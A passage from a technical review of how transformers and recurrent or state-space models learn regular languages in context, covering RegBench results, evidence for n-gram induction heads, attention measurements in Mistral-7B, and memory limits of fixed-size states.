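GLA's top prediction was an illegal symbol almost half the time. RetNet usually predicted a legal symbol, but its probabilities were nearly twice as far from the true ones as the transformer's. The paper doesn't report how these scores vary across random seeds, though the gaps are large.

Associative recall separated the architectures much less clearly. Akyürek and colleagues used a vocabulary of 40 tokens and inputs of 382 tokens, the average length of a RegBench problem. With 5,000 training examples, every neural model except S4 learned the task, though the convolutional models, the LSTM and RWKV fell behind with fewer. An architecture's success at looking up a single pair therefore does not reliably predict how well it estimates whole distributions.

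Early in a problem, the transformer had little lead over simple counting. Over the first 100 symbols, the predictions of a 12-layer transformer trained on 2,500 problems were at an average distance of 0.36 from the true distribution, compared with 0.38 for both the order-2 baseline and Baum–Welch, and 0.41 for the order-1 baseline. If this transformer is comparable to the one with an overall distance of 0.203, its distance over the remaining symbols must have averaged about 0.15.

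RetNet's average over entire problems, 0.392, is slightly worse than the order-2 baseline's average over the first 100 symbols, when the baseline has the fewest counts.

### The effect of depth

No architecture did well with a single layer. This fits the theory for transformers, since a compact one-layer model cannot compute even order-1 counts exactly. Recurrent and convolutional networks also failed, but the one-layer proofs do not cover them.

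With more layers, the transformers became steadily more accurate on new languages, while the other architectures began to overfit, fitting the training problems better without improving on new ones. Training goes through the same problems 200 or 400 times, so any of these networks, including the transformers, can easily memorise those languages, just as small transformers memorised fixed sets of Markov chains.

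Kapl and colleagues offer some evidence about what the depth is for. They trained 12-layer transformers on 40,000 RegBench problems and compared three designs. The standard design has 12 independent layers, the looped design applies the same two layers six times, and the grown design starts training as a shallower network and reaches 12 layers by duplicating its middle layers. The looped and grown models both predicted new languages more accurately than the standard one. Their advantage appeared after about 15 symbols of the first string and was largest around the fourth string.

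The looped model used vectors of 256 numbers and the standard model used vectors of 128, so the models differed in width as well as depth. Even so, the looped model's two layers contain only about two-thirds as many weights as the standard model's twelve. A transformer apparently doesn't need many different layers for this task, as long as it can apply the ones it has several times in a row.

### An unexpected ranking

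Akyürek and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that transformers learn regular languages in context better than recurrent networks do. Recurrent networks might seem better suited to the task because, like an automaton, they carry a state forward and update it with each symbol. The paper cites theoretical work by Merrill, according to which simple recurrent networks can recognise regular languages, and a later result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers of bounded precision cannot recognise some of them.

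The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. In the theoretical work, the language is fixed and the weights can be tailored to it. In RegBench, the same weights have to serve every language, so the network must infer the transitions from the examples in its context. A transformer can look back at those examples at every step, whereas a recurrent network has to store all that it has inferred in a state of limited size. Since RegBench strings have at most 50 symbols and short contexts often reveal the automaton's state, the benchmark also rarely includes the long dependencies that are hard for transformers in theory.

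The comparison of the ten architectures dates from 2024, so it omits newer recurrent designs, and it used networks far smaller than commercial language models. Its test languages come from the same random process as its training languages. Akyürek and colleagues list generalisation beyond that process and more expressive types of language among the open questions.

### Later uses and variants

RegBench soon became a standard test for alternatives to the transformer. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) used it in an early comparison of Mamba with transformers and scored the models by accuracy. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) used it as one of three synthetic tests for DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that the paper shows how to train in parallel.

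*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) changes the task by drawing its training sequences from only 100 automata. It tests how well trained models perform when random tokens replace 4 of the 32 labels in the input, or when 4 of the 32 samples come from a different automaton. With so few training languages, a model may memorise them, so the results are not directly comparable with scores on the original benchmark.

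Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, tested general-purpose language models that had no special training for the task, including GPT-5. They used random automata with three states and three symbols. In one task, the model saw 30 ten-symbol strings that the automaton accepted and had to extend a new five-symbol prefix to an accepted string. In the other, it saw a string with a 0 or 1 after each symbol, showing whether the automaton accepted the string up to that point, and had to predict the last 0 or 1.

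One of their automata has a state that is more fully hidden than any in RegBench. Its symbols a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, and its state is the running total modulo 3. Replacing any one symbol with another, however far back, changes the current state, so the last few symbols alone give no information about it. Gupta and colleagues say that such an automaton has no "resets", sequences of symbols that always lead to the same state. It would be useless in RegBench, where only the set of legal next symbols matters, because all three symbols are legal in every state. It is useful only when the task is to tell accepted strings from rejected ones.

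No n-gram model can solve every problem of this kind, whatever its order. Yet simple n-gram baselines did better than all the language models when the prompt did not explain how the strings arose:

| Method | Completing a string | Predicting the last mark |
|---|---|---|
| Search through all three-state automata | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| N-gram baseline, context order 5 | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| Best language model | 82.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 88.7% (Qwen 2.5-7B) |

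The exhaustive search was feasible because there are only 78,786 such automata. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on just 30 of them, so those scores are less certain than the ones for open models, which they tested on 1,000.

Transformers trained on RegBench learned larger automata and outperformed n-gram models, so Gupta and colleagues do not attribute the poor results to the transformer architecture. The prompt also made a considerable difference. When told that a three-state automaton had produced the marks and asked to reason step by step, GPT-5 predicted 96.7% of them correctly, about as many as the exhaustive search.

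## Evidence that trained transformers use n-gram heads

An n-gram head and a method that infers the automaton's states can get similar scores on RegBench, because the last two symbols often identify the state. Scores alone can't establish how a transformer makes its predictions, so Akyürek and colleagues examined where their models' heads attend, what information the hidden vectors contain, and which simpler predictors the outputs resemble. They conclude that n-gram heads explain the transformers' success.

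### Where the heads attend

For the attention maps, Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer on 2,500 problems. They plotted its attention between symbols 50 and 80 of a test problem and marked each symbol with the automaton's current state.

The heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous symbol, which is the stacked design for gathering a window, here of two symbols. The head in layer 5 appeared to match these windows. When the input ended in "n h", this head attended to every symbol that directly followed an earlier "n h".

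Other kinds of head would have attended elsewhere. In the first of the two example automata above, "b b" and "c b" both lead to state 3. If the input ends in "b b", three kinds of head would behave as follows:

| Type of head | Attends to the symbols that followed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary induction head | every earlier b |
| N-gram head of order 2 | every earlier "b b" |
| Head that matches automaton states | every earlier "b b" or "c b" |

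The layer-5 head followed the second pattern. It did not seem to favour symbols that the automaton had generated from the same state, which we might expect it to do if the model had inferred the automaton.

The pattern is clear, but it comes from a short stretch of one problem in one model. Akyürek and colleagues describe only three of the eight heads, so a later layer might combine the different contexts that lead to the same state. Attention weights also show where a head gets its information but not how much that information affects the prediction.

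### What the hidden vectors contain

A probe is a small separate network trained to predict some quantity from a model's hidden vectors. Akyürek and colleagues gave each probe the vector at one position and a possible next symbol, and trained it to predict how often that symbol had followed the current context, either as a raw count or as a share of everything that had followed that context. They trained a separate probe for every layer and reported the best layer for each model.

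Probes recovered order-0 frequencies fairly easily from all the architectures. At orders 1 and 2, they made much smaller errors on transformers than on the other models, and larger transformers generally gave better order-2 results. Transformers had no clear advantage when probed for raw counts. Probes that tested whether a particular context and next symbol had occurred together at all also worked best on transformers, followed by RetNet and Mamba.

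We would expect n-gram heads to produce this difference between frequencies and counts. Attention weights add up to 1, so a head that attends equally to all matches passes on the frequency of each symbol after the context, but not the number of examples. Its output is the same whether a symbol followed the context in one case out of two or in ten out of twenty.

However, a probe can find information that the model never uses. Any model that predicts well would probably contain these frequencies, because it must compute approximately the right next-symbol probabilities, and these are close to the observed frequencies whichever method the model uses. The transformers also predicted best on the benchmark, which may partly explain why they led in the probe tests.

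The last probe used vectors from two positions to predict whether the automaton was in the same state at both. It too worked better on transformers than on the other architectures. This result alone is not enough to show that transformers infer the automaton's states, because a model that only counts could also do well on this test. The automaton is usually in the same state at two positions with the same recent symbols, and often at two positions with similar predicted continuations.

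### Which predictors the outputs resemble

Akyürek and colleagues also measured how far a 12-layer transformer's predictions were from those of other methods. Besides the n-gram and Baum–Welch baselines, they included a new model, in effect an n-gram model that learns its own smoothing. It computes the frequencies of the possible next symbols at context orders 0, 1 and 2 and passes only these frequencies to a network with one hidden layer, which they trained on the same problems as the transformers.

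The distances below are averages over the first 100 symbols of the test problems:

| Predictor | Total variation distance from the 12-layer transformer |
|---|---|
| Learned combination of n-gram frequencies | 0.16 |
| N-gram baseline, context order 2 | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch | 0.31 |
| True distribution | 0.36 |

The strongest evidence is that the learned combination approximates the transformer fairly closely using only the frequencies up to order 2, so the transformer's early predictions cannot depend very heavily on anything else. Still, a distance of 0.16 means that, on average, 16% of the probability would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. Some of this gap may be due to chance, since two transformers trained from different random starting weights would not make identical predictions either.

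The larger distances are weaker evidence about the transformer's method. The Baum–Welch baseline has too many transition probabilities to estimate reliably from so few symbols, so a transformer could infer the automaton's states by a better method and still differ from the baseline. The distance from the true distribution is also inconclusive, because no method can determine an unfamiliar language from so few symbols. A comparison with the ideal predictor would be more informative, but that predictor is impractical to compute.

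A two-layer transformer was closer to the order-1 baseline (0.20) than to the order-2 baseline (0.25). This fits the idea that models use extra layers to gather longer contexts. However, two layers can be enough for longer contexts, since the two-layer models that Rajaraman and colleagues trained came close to the optimal loss on Markov chains up to order 4.

All three methods leave the model unchanged, so they cannot show what it would predict without its n-gram head. A more direct experiment would replace the older symbol in each stored context with a random one and keep the newer symbol. If the layer-5 head is responsible for the order-2 predictions, the model should then make order-1 predictions instead.

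Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that each method has limitations but argue that the results support the same conclusion. However, the attention maps come from an eight-layer model, while the output distances come from 12-layer and two-layer models. Together, the results are good evidence that transformers compute something close to smoothed order-2 frequencies, but the evidence that they use n-gram heads to do so comes mainly from the attention maps.

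The evidence from Markov chains is more complete, because D'Angelo and colleagues also examined trained weights and showed that a hand-built circuit could perform the task. However, they did not remove heads from the trained models either.

### Tracking hidden states

The main alternative is that transformers track hidden states. The best predictor of a process with hidden states uses a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. Suppose someone knows the first example automaton but sees only one b from the middle of a long string. Their belief is 60% for state 1 and 40% for state 3, and each further symbol changes it. Unlike an n-gram head of fixed order, a belief state can retain information from arbitrarily far back.

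Some small transformers seem to represent beliefs. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes a transformer trained on a hidden Markov model with three states. A belief about three states corresponds to a point in a triangle, and for this process the possible points form a fractal. A linear projection of the final residual stream closely reproduced this fractal, and the representation became more accurate as the loss fell. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks represent beliefs in the same way, and interprets attention in transformers as moving information within the space of possible beliefs.

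*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares a transformer with 2.68 million parameters to the forward algorithm, which updates the belief exactly after every observation. For sequences up to the training length of 20, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits. The error was still small for longer sequences, but it was more than 150 times larger at length 30, at 0.0125 bits, and reached 0.0288 bits at length 50.

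Not every transformer of about this size is as precise. One that the researchers used to compare architectures had an error of 0.049 bits. Matching the entropy is also easier than matching the probabilities, because two distributions can have the same entropy but favour different outcomes.

A long enough window of observations can produce much the same results as a belief state. Attention can directly reach every observation in a sequence of 20, and in many processes old observations soon lose their influence, so a belief that uses only the last few is nearly exact. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports this kind of solution in a transformer trained on a single hidden Markov model. A linear probe could read recent observations from the hidden vectors after the attention layer, and the model's weights on the last eight observations almost exactly matched the best possible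 weights for a window of that length.

Even this result is not evidence for an n-gram head. The hidden Markov model was the same in every training sequence, so the transformer could store the model's probabilities in its weights. It needed something like copying heads to gather the window, but it did not need to search for earlier occurrences of the same context. The experiment on belief geometry also used a single process throughout. On RegBench, a model that tracked states would first have to infer the transitions from the examples, which is much harder.

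*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) studies this harder case, in which a general-purpose model receives input generated by an unfamiliar process. Either mechanism could still produce accurate predictions there. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that transformers may learn certain hidden Markov models less well than recurrent networks do. It adds that n-gram statistics can approximate a transformer's predictions, but that how the model selects the right rule for its input is still an open question.

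The second example automaton would separate the two explanations. After a run of a's, its state depends on whether the run is odd or even:

| Input ends in | Order-2 counting on a long input | Tracking the state |
|---|---|---|
| an even run of a's | a 1/2, c 1/3, b 1/6 | a 1/2, c 1/2 |
| an odd run of three or more a's | a 1/2, c 1/3, b 1/6 | a 1/2, b 1/2 |

An order-2 n-gram head would make the same prediction for a run of any length, while a model that tracked the state would alternate between b and c as the run grew. Short contexts usually suffice in RegBench, so an average over all its problems would hardly show the difference.

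### Changing what induction heads can use

Researchers have run more direct causal tests on models trained on ordinary text. Scherlis's replication suggested that some induction heads in small models respond to two matching tokens. Redwood Research then examined this in more detail in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, using an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads.

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about which information matters inside a model. The researchers replace every value that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with the corresponding value from a randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before.

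The researchers first replaced the entire output of the two induction heads. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 when the current token was one for which induction tends to be useful. They then measured how much of this 0.053 increase each hypothesis recovered.

In the textbook account, the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the token that the previous-token head supplies, and the value only on the token to be copied. This recovered just 35% of the difference. The researchers then allowed the heads to use more information:

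| Information available to the induction heads | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads on the same tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the exact attention of the previous-token head and of heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

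The third row is the relevant one for n-gram heads. Its "last three tokens" are the token at the position itself and the two before it. Including them raised the recovered share from 62% to 76%, and no smaller set of positions captured nearly all of this effect. In the post's running example, the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". To predict "ley" the second time the name appears, a head can match both "D" and "urs". A key that contains three tokens, including the one to be copied, allows a match of at most order 2.

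The experiment shows that the additional tokens matter, but not that the heads compare them with each other. The post also suggests they might help a head recognise which tokens are worth copying. To separate these possibilities, a test would have to vary whether the tokens in the key and the query match while controlling for which tokens they are.

### Removing heads from larger models

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) came closer to directly testing longer contexts in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*. They gave language models sequences of random tokens in which the same tokens appeared in several fixed orders. In a small example, the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" each appear many times, in random order. Within the second chunk, c is followed by a, and within the third, it is followed by b. An ordinary induction head therefore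 can't reliably copy the right token based on c alone, but the tokens before c help determine which one is right.

Saanum and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and all learned to predict the sequences. Induction heads in the earlier layers attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token in any chunk. Several induction heads in the later layers learned to attend to such tokens from the right kind of chunk. Saanum and colleagues call these adaptive induction heads, and note that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had already reported a head with signs of this behaviour. They also reproduced their results in four other models, including Gemma2-2B and Llama3.2-3B.

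Setting the output of all induction heads to zero left the two smaller models predicting no better than chance. The largest model remained above chance, but its accuracy fell severely. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect. The models therefore needed induction heads for the task. However, the experiment removed ordinary and adaptive induction heads together, so it does not measure how much longer matches contributed.

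In another experiment, on the model with 1.5 billion parameters, Saanum and colleagues removed a single previous-token head and examined the effect on an adaptive induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right kind of chunk.

Another part of the model must therefore have supplied the single-token match, while the removed head supplied the longer context. A head that attends only one token back can supply longer context if earlier layers have added information about older tokens to the previous position, as in the stacked design for copying heads. The researchers also found a head that attended to several preceding tokens at once, similar to the single copying head that gathers a whole window.

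This is good causal evidence that a copying head can give an induction head more than one token of context. But it covers only one pair of heads, and the measured effect was on the second head's attention rather than on the model's predictions. It also doesn't show that the induction head compares the window token by token. Linear probes on several heads predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the previous chunk was of the same type as the current one, so the induction head might use this kind of summary of the chunk instead of matching an n-gram.

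The natural-language example in the same paper suggests that more than n-gram matching is involved. The text mentions visiting San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, and ends with a remark about the Alamo and "how much I liked San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an earlier induction head attended about equally to both. Since "liked San" had not occurred before, an order-2 match could not explain this preference. The head, or an earlier part of the model, must have used the association between San Antonio and the Alamo, either from the text or from training.

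*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest scores for ordinary induction in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and compared this with removing randomly chosen heads. In a separate condition, it blocked only the induction pattern in the high-scoring heads' attention. A similar experiment could help isolate n-gram heads by blocking attention to two-token matches while leaving single-token matches in place.

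The results of removing heads also depend on the measure used. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning. The damaged models were worse at ordinary prediction, which left more tokens that in-context learning could help predict. An experiment on n-gram heads should therefore measure predictions that require a longer context.

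Redundancy can also hide a head's effect. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meanings. Removing either set barely affected how well Llama-2-7b copied English words, because the other set could copy them too. Without the exact-token heads, language models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word. So a model might use n-gram heads even if removing them made little difference to its overall loss.

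### Attention to longer matches in Mistral-7B

The most detailed measurements of longer matches in a language model come from *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026). Oskin recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 extracts from four Project Gutenberg novels. Each extract was 2,048 tokens long, and he examined the attention from 102,400 positions in total.

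For each earlier token, Oskin counted how many consecutive tokens directly before it matched the end of the current text. This count is the context order of the match. He then divided the attention the token received by the head's average attention to tokens at a similar distance. A ratio of 1 means that the head gave the match no extra attention. He excluded attention sinks, such as the beginning-of-sequence token, which heads attend to when there is nothing useful to retrieve.

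The table gives the average over all heads, weighted by the amount of attention they contributed, and the values for five individual heads:

| Head | Ratio for a one-token match | Two tokens | Three or more | Share of the head's attention on any match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 | – |
| Layer 18, head 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 | 51% |
| Layer 18, head 2 | 15.9 | 79.7 | 86.1 | 31% |
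| Layer 20, head 6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 | 16% |
| Layer 15, head 21 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 3% |
| Layer 20, head 20 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3% |

On average, a token after a two-token match received more than twice as much attention as one after a single-token match. Induction heads that respond to more than one token of context were also common in this model. Of the 107 heads with a ratio of at least 3 for single-token matches, 101 had a ratio at least 1.5 times as high for longer matches.

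Oskin interprets the results as the same exponential weighting of overlap that D'Angelo and colleagues found in small transformers, but the figures only partly fit that rule. Under exponential weighting, each additional matching token would multiply the attention by the same factor. The average ratio instead rises by a factor of 2.2 from one matching token to two, and by only 1.2 from two to three or more.

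Oskin gives separate figures for 13 heads in layers 15 to 22. In five of them, the ratio is slightly lower for matches of three or more tokens than for two-token matches. These heads may give less weight to older tokens, or their attention to a two-token match may already be so high that it can't rise much further. The census counts only unbroken matches, so it cannot show whether heads use contexts with gaps.

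Oskin also measured attention to earlier copies of the current token, rather than to the tokens after them, and found a similar preference for longer repeats, so the preference is not specific to n-gram heads. The average ratios were almost the same for one and two tokens (1.72 and 3.80) and somewhat higher for three or more (5.6 instead of 4.6). Four of the 13 heads attended more to the copies than to the tokens that followed. A head that attends to a copy cannot retrieve the next token directly, because a position contains no information about later tokens, but it may still help find the relevant passage.

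Attention to matches of any length makes up only about 1.4% of all attention, sinks included. Sinks receive about 60%. Of the rest, 1.7% goes to the token after the last occurrence of the current token, and another 1.7% goes to the token after the last position with a similar, rather than identical, representation, as measured by hidden vectors from the middle of the model. Oskin does not give a separate share for matches of two or more tokens.

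A small share of attention can still have a large effect, because most positions in a novel offer no useful repetition and an n-gram head can make a large difference at the few that do. Oskin did not remove any heads, so the census does not measure this effect. It also controls for distance but not for content. Repeated pairs of tokens in a novel are often names or set phrases, which might attract attention for other reasons. Testing on sequences of random tokens, like those in the earliest work on induction heads, would rule this out. Code and legal documents might give quite different shares, since they contain more repetition than novels.

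Oskin tested separately whether longer matches explain which earlier passage the model copies from. He selected 16 heads that often attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, then predicted whatever had followed that occurrence. To see what the heads' choices added, he measured how much each rule improved a simple text-based predictor's agreement with Mistral-7B's most probable next token. Choosing heads on one half of the novels and testing on the other, in both directions, gave the following gains:

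| How the rule chooses the earlier occurrence | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The 16 heads' attention | 1.56 and 1.60 |
| Best method based on the text alone | up to 0.96 |
| Most recent occurrence | 0.59 and 0.74 |

One of the text-based methods chose the occurrence with the longest matching context, as an n-gram head would. It chose the same occurrence as the heads only about half the time. In about a tenth of all cases, the heads' choice gave the right prediction and the longest match did not. In nearly four-fifths of those cases, the token just before the current one differed between the heads' chosen passage and the current text. For example, the heads completed "to pay the" with "coach" from "to tell the coach" in the preceding scene.

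These disagreements necessarily favour passages with little overlap, because the alternative is always the longest match. Oskin also did not measure how common such passages were among all those available. The same heads attend more to longer matches when the text contains them, but otherwise they often find a relevant passage by its content, which the count-based account of n-gram heads does not cover.

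## Why recurrent and state-space models fall behind, and when they do not

An n-gram head compares the end of the input with every earlier position, so it needs access to all of them. Recurrent and state-space models instead keep a fixed-size summary, called the state, and update it at each token. On long inputs, they need less memory and computation than attention, whose memory grows with every token and whose total computation grows with the square of the length. But in the 2024 comparison on RegBench, they did much worse than transformers. Limited memory can explain at most part of this gap, because RegBench problems are short.

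### How the state changes with each token

Most of these models use some version of the update

state(i) = A × state(i − 1) + B × x(i)

where x(i) is the vector at position i. A determines how quickly the old content fades, and B determines what the new token adds. Akyürek and colleagues classify the architectures by how far A and B depend on the input:

| Type of update | What depends on the input | Architectures |
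|---|---|---|
| Input-independent | neither A nor B | S4 |
| Partly input-dependent | what enters the state, or a gate on the output | Linear Transformer, RetNet, RWKV, H3, Hyena |
| Fully input-dependent | both A and B | Mamba, GLA, LSTM |

One layer of S4 is equivalent to a convolution, a weighted sum over past tokens in which each token's weight depends only on its distance from the current position. The layer therefore cannot retain some tokens longer than others based on their content.

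RetNet stores the past in a matrix H. At each position, it multiplies every coordinate of the key by every coordinate of the value and adds the products to H:

H(i) = λ H(i − 1) + key(i) value(i)ᵀ

output(i) = sum of λ^(i − j) × (query(i) · key(j)) × value(j) over all j ≤ i

The second line resembles attention without the softmax. The keys and values depend on the input, but the decay rate λ does not. RetNet also rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, while the Linear Transformer has neither the rotation nor the decay. A decay rate below 1 interferes with counting. With λ = 0.99, a match from 200 tokens back counts 0.13 times as much as a current one.

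Mamba and GLA compute the decay from the current token, so they can preserve the state after one token and clear it after another. The LSTM can do this too, but its new state is a non-linear function of the old one, which rules out efficient parallel training.

Models with more input-dependence did not always do better on RegBench. With 2,500 training problems, GLA, whose gates depend on the input, did much worse than RetNet, whose decay is fixed. One possible reason, which Akyürek and colleagues did not test, is that RetNet's rotation makes a match depend on the distance between tokens, which helps the model relate a token to its neighbour. GLA has to get this information from its gates.

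### How much memory RegBench requires

RegBench languages use up to 18 symbols. With 18 symbols, a full table of order-2 probabilities has 18 × 18 = 324 contexts. Each context has 17 free probabilities, since the last one follows from the others, so the table holds 5,508 numbers. A problem contains only 382 tokens on average. A transformer keeps a key and a value for each token, so it can compute statistics from them later without fixing in advance which ones to track.

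A recurrent model has to store everything it may need in its state, but it doesn't need the full table, because most of it is empty. An average RegBench automaton has about 50 two-edge paths, so only around 50 of the 324 contexts occur in a typical problem, each followed by two or three different symbols.

The state could even store the whole problem exactly. With 18 symbols and a separator, each token carries at most log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 bits, so 382 tokens need about 1,620 bits. Fifty-one 32-bit numbers can hold that much, and even the smallest models in the comparison had vectors of 64 numbers.

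Nor does attention necessarily store more numbers. Suppose that a layer has one head and that its keys and values are as wide as the model's vectors. The following table compares what attention keeps after 382 tokens with the state of a linear-attention layer:

| Width | Attention: 382 keys and 382 values | Linear attention: one square matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 48,896 | 4,096 |
| 256 | 195,584 | 65,536 |
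| 1,024 | 782,336 | 1,048,576 |

At the largest width that Akyürek and colleagues tried, the fixed state is larger than attention's store of keys and values.

Hyena is further evidence that memory is not the only problem. It has no recurrent form and works directly on the whole past, so it does not have to compress anything, yet it was among the architectures that fell well behind on RegBench. Its filters weight each earlier position by its distance from the current one, not by whether the contexts match. Gates computed from the input can then strengthen or suppress particular coordinates, but this is a much weaker form of comparison than attention.

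### What comparing contexts adds

Linear attention does compare queries with keys, but without the exponential in the softmax it compares whole contexts poorly. Consider again the input a b c c b a b a c a b, in which the last two tokens are "a b". Suppose that each key has separate slots for the two preceding tokens. The dot product of query and key is then the number of places that agree, and linear attention uses this number directly as the weight:

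| Position | Token there | Two tokens before it | Weight in linear attention | Weight in softmax attention with β = ln 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | c | a b | 2 | 9 |
| 8 | a | a b | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | a | c b | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | a | a c | 1 | 3 |
| 4, 5, 7, 9, 11 | c, b, b, c, b | no agreement | 0 | 1 each |

After normalisation, linear attention gives a probability of 4/6 to a and 2/6 to c. Adding the counts of tokens that followed b to the counts of tokens that came two places after a would give the same result, so the pair "a b" has no effect of its own. If the next token depended on the combination of the two preceding tokens but on neither alone, this layer could not detect it, however long the input. Softmax attention avoids this problem because its exponential gives exact matches extra weight.

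Linear attention can count pairs only if the keys for different pairs point in different directions. To keep the counts completely separate, it needs one direction for every possible context, whereas softmax attention needs only one slot for each place in the window. With 18 symbols, the requirements are:

| Context order | Coordinates in softmax attention's keys | Coordinates in linear attention's keys |
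|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 36 | 324 |
| 3 | 54 | 5,832 |

Each problem contains only about 50 of the 324 pairs, but the pairs vary between problems, so a trained network cannot reserve directions for them in advance. It can instead use directions that overlap slightly. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of magnitude about 1/8, so each unrelated context adds a little noise to the estimate. Softmax attention would suppress most of this noise, while linear attention passes it on to later layers.

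A feed-forward layer can also build features for particular pairs of tokens once an earlier layer has brought information about both to the same position. Models without softmax attention can therefore learn order-2 statistics in principle, but they need more width or more processing. This may help explain why they needed many more training problems on RegBench.

### Recall and copying

Simple recall tests show when state size starts to matter. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a harder form of associative recall with many key-value pairs and several queries. Whenever a key reappears, the model must predict the token that followed it earlier. An ordinary induction head can do this, so the task requires matching only a single token, with no averaging over different continuations.

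According to Akyürek and colleagues, *Zoology* found larger differences between architectures when the vocabulary exceeded 1,000 tokens and the model had to answer several queries. Their own recall test used 40 tokens, and almost every architecture learned it with enough training. The results may differ because tokens need separate directions, and a vector of 64 numbers has room for 40 directions without overlap but not for 1,000. A small vocabulary can therefore hide a weakness that becomes serious on ordinary text, which has a far larger vocabulary.

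A better update rule can make a considerable difference even when the state has a fixed size. *ZeroS* tested several architectures on the Mechanistic Architecture Design (MAD) benchmark, a set of small synthetic tasks. Three of these test recall. One uses plain key-value pairs, one mixes in irrelevant tokens, and the third, called fuzzy recall, was much harder for every model:

| Model | Recall accuracy | Recall accuracy with noise | Fuzzy recall accuracy |
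|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 100% | 100% | 35.7% |
| ZeroS | 99.9% | 96.1% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 94.1% | 86.8% | 29.8% |
| Linear attention | 91.0% | 75.6% | 8.2% |
| Mamba | 90.4% | 90.1% | 6.7% |
| GLA | 80.8% | 81.6% | 6.9% |

DeltaNet did better than the transformer on all three tasks, and ZeroS did better on the first two, although neither model keeps a separate record of every token. On the *Zoology* task, ZeroS was about as accurate as ordinary attention in most configurations. These tests use short sequences, so they do not contradict the claim that a fixed-size state must eventually run out of space.

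*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while the size of a fixed-size state limits how long a string a model can copy. If two strings leave such a model in the same state, it will produce the same copy for both. To copy every string of length L over S symbols, it therefore needs a different state for each of the S^L strings, which takes at least L × log₂ S bits. For random strings over 26 letters, that is 470 bits for 100 letters and 4.7 million bits for a million letters.

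An n-gram head shows how a small transformer can avoid this limit. At each step, the head looks up the last k letters of the copy in the original and reads off the letter that follows. This works as long as no run of k letters occurs twice in the original. The expected number of such repetitions in a random string is about

L² / (2 × S^k)

For 100 random letters, the expected number of repetitions is about 190 at order 1, 7 at order 2 and 0.3 at order 3. With each additional letter of context, the string can be √26 (about five) times longer for the same expected number of repetitions, so the length the head can handle grows exponentially with the context order. The head doesn't need larger weights for a longer string, but the transformer has to store every letter.

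In experiments, Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers learned synthetic copying tasks more efficiently and generalised better than models with a fixed-size state. Pretrained transformers were also much better than pretrained state-space models at copying and retrieving information from their input. But copying is an especially demanding test of memory because every token of a random string matters. A model can predict a Markov chain without storing the order of most tokens, as long as it keeps the right counts.

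### When one layer of Mamba is enough

A fixed-size state can be an advantage on Markov chains. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba-2 and transformers on the in-context Markov task, mostly with a two-token vocabulary. A single-layer Mamba-2 closely matched the optimal predictor, which estimates probabilities from counts with add-α smoothing. A one-layer transformer failed, and a two-layer transformer succeeded but matched the optimal predictor less closely than Mamba-2 did.

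Mamba's advantage comes from a short convolution that combines each token with the few preceding tokens before the model updates its state. This convolution serves the same function as the copying heads in a transformer, but it is in the same layer that does the counting.

For order 1, the counting works as follows. The state acts as a table with a row for each context token and a column for each next token:

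1. The convolution gives the model the current token and the one before it.
2. The model adds one to the entry for this pair, and leaves all the other entries unchanged.
3. The current token selects its own row, which contains the counts of everything that has followed it so far.
4. The output layer adds the smoothing constant and divides by the total.

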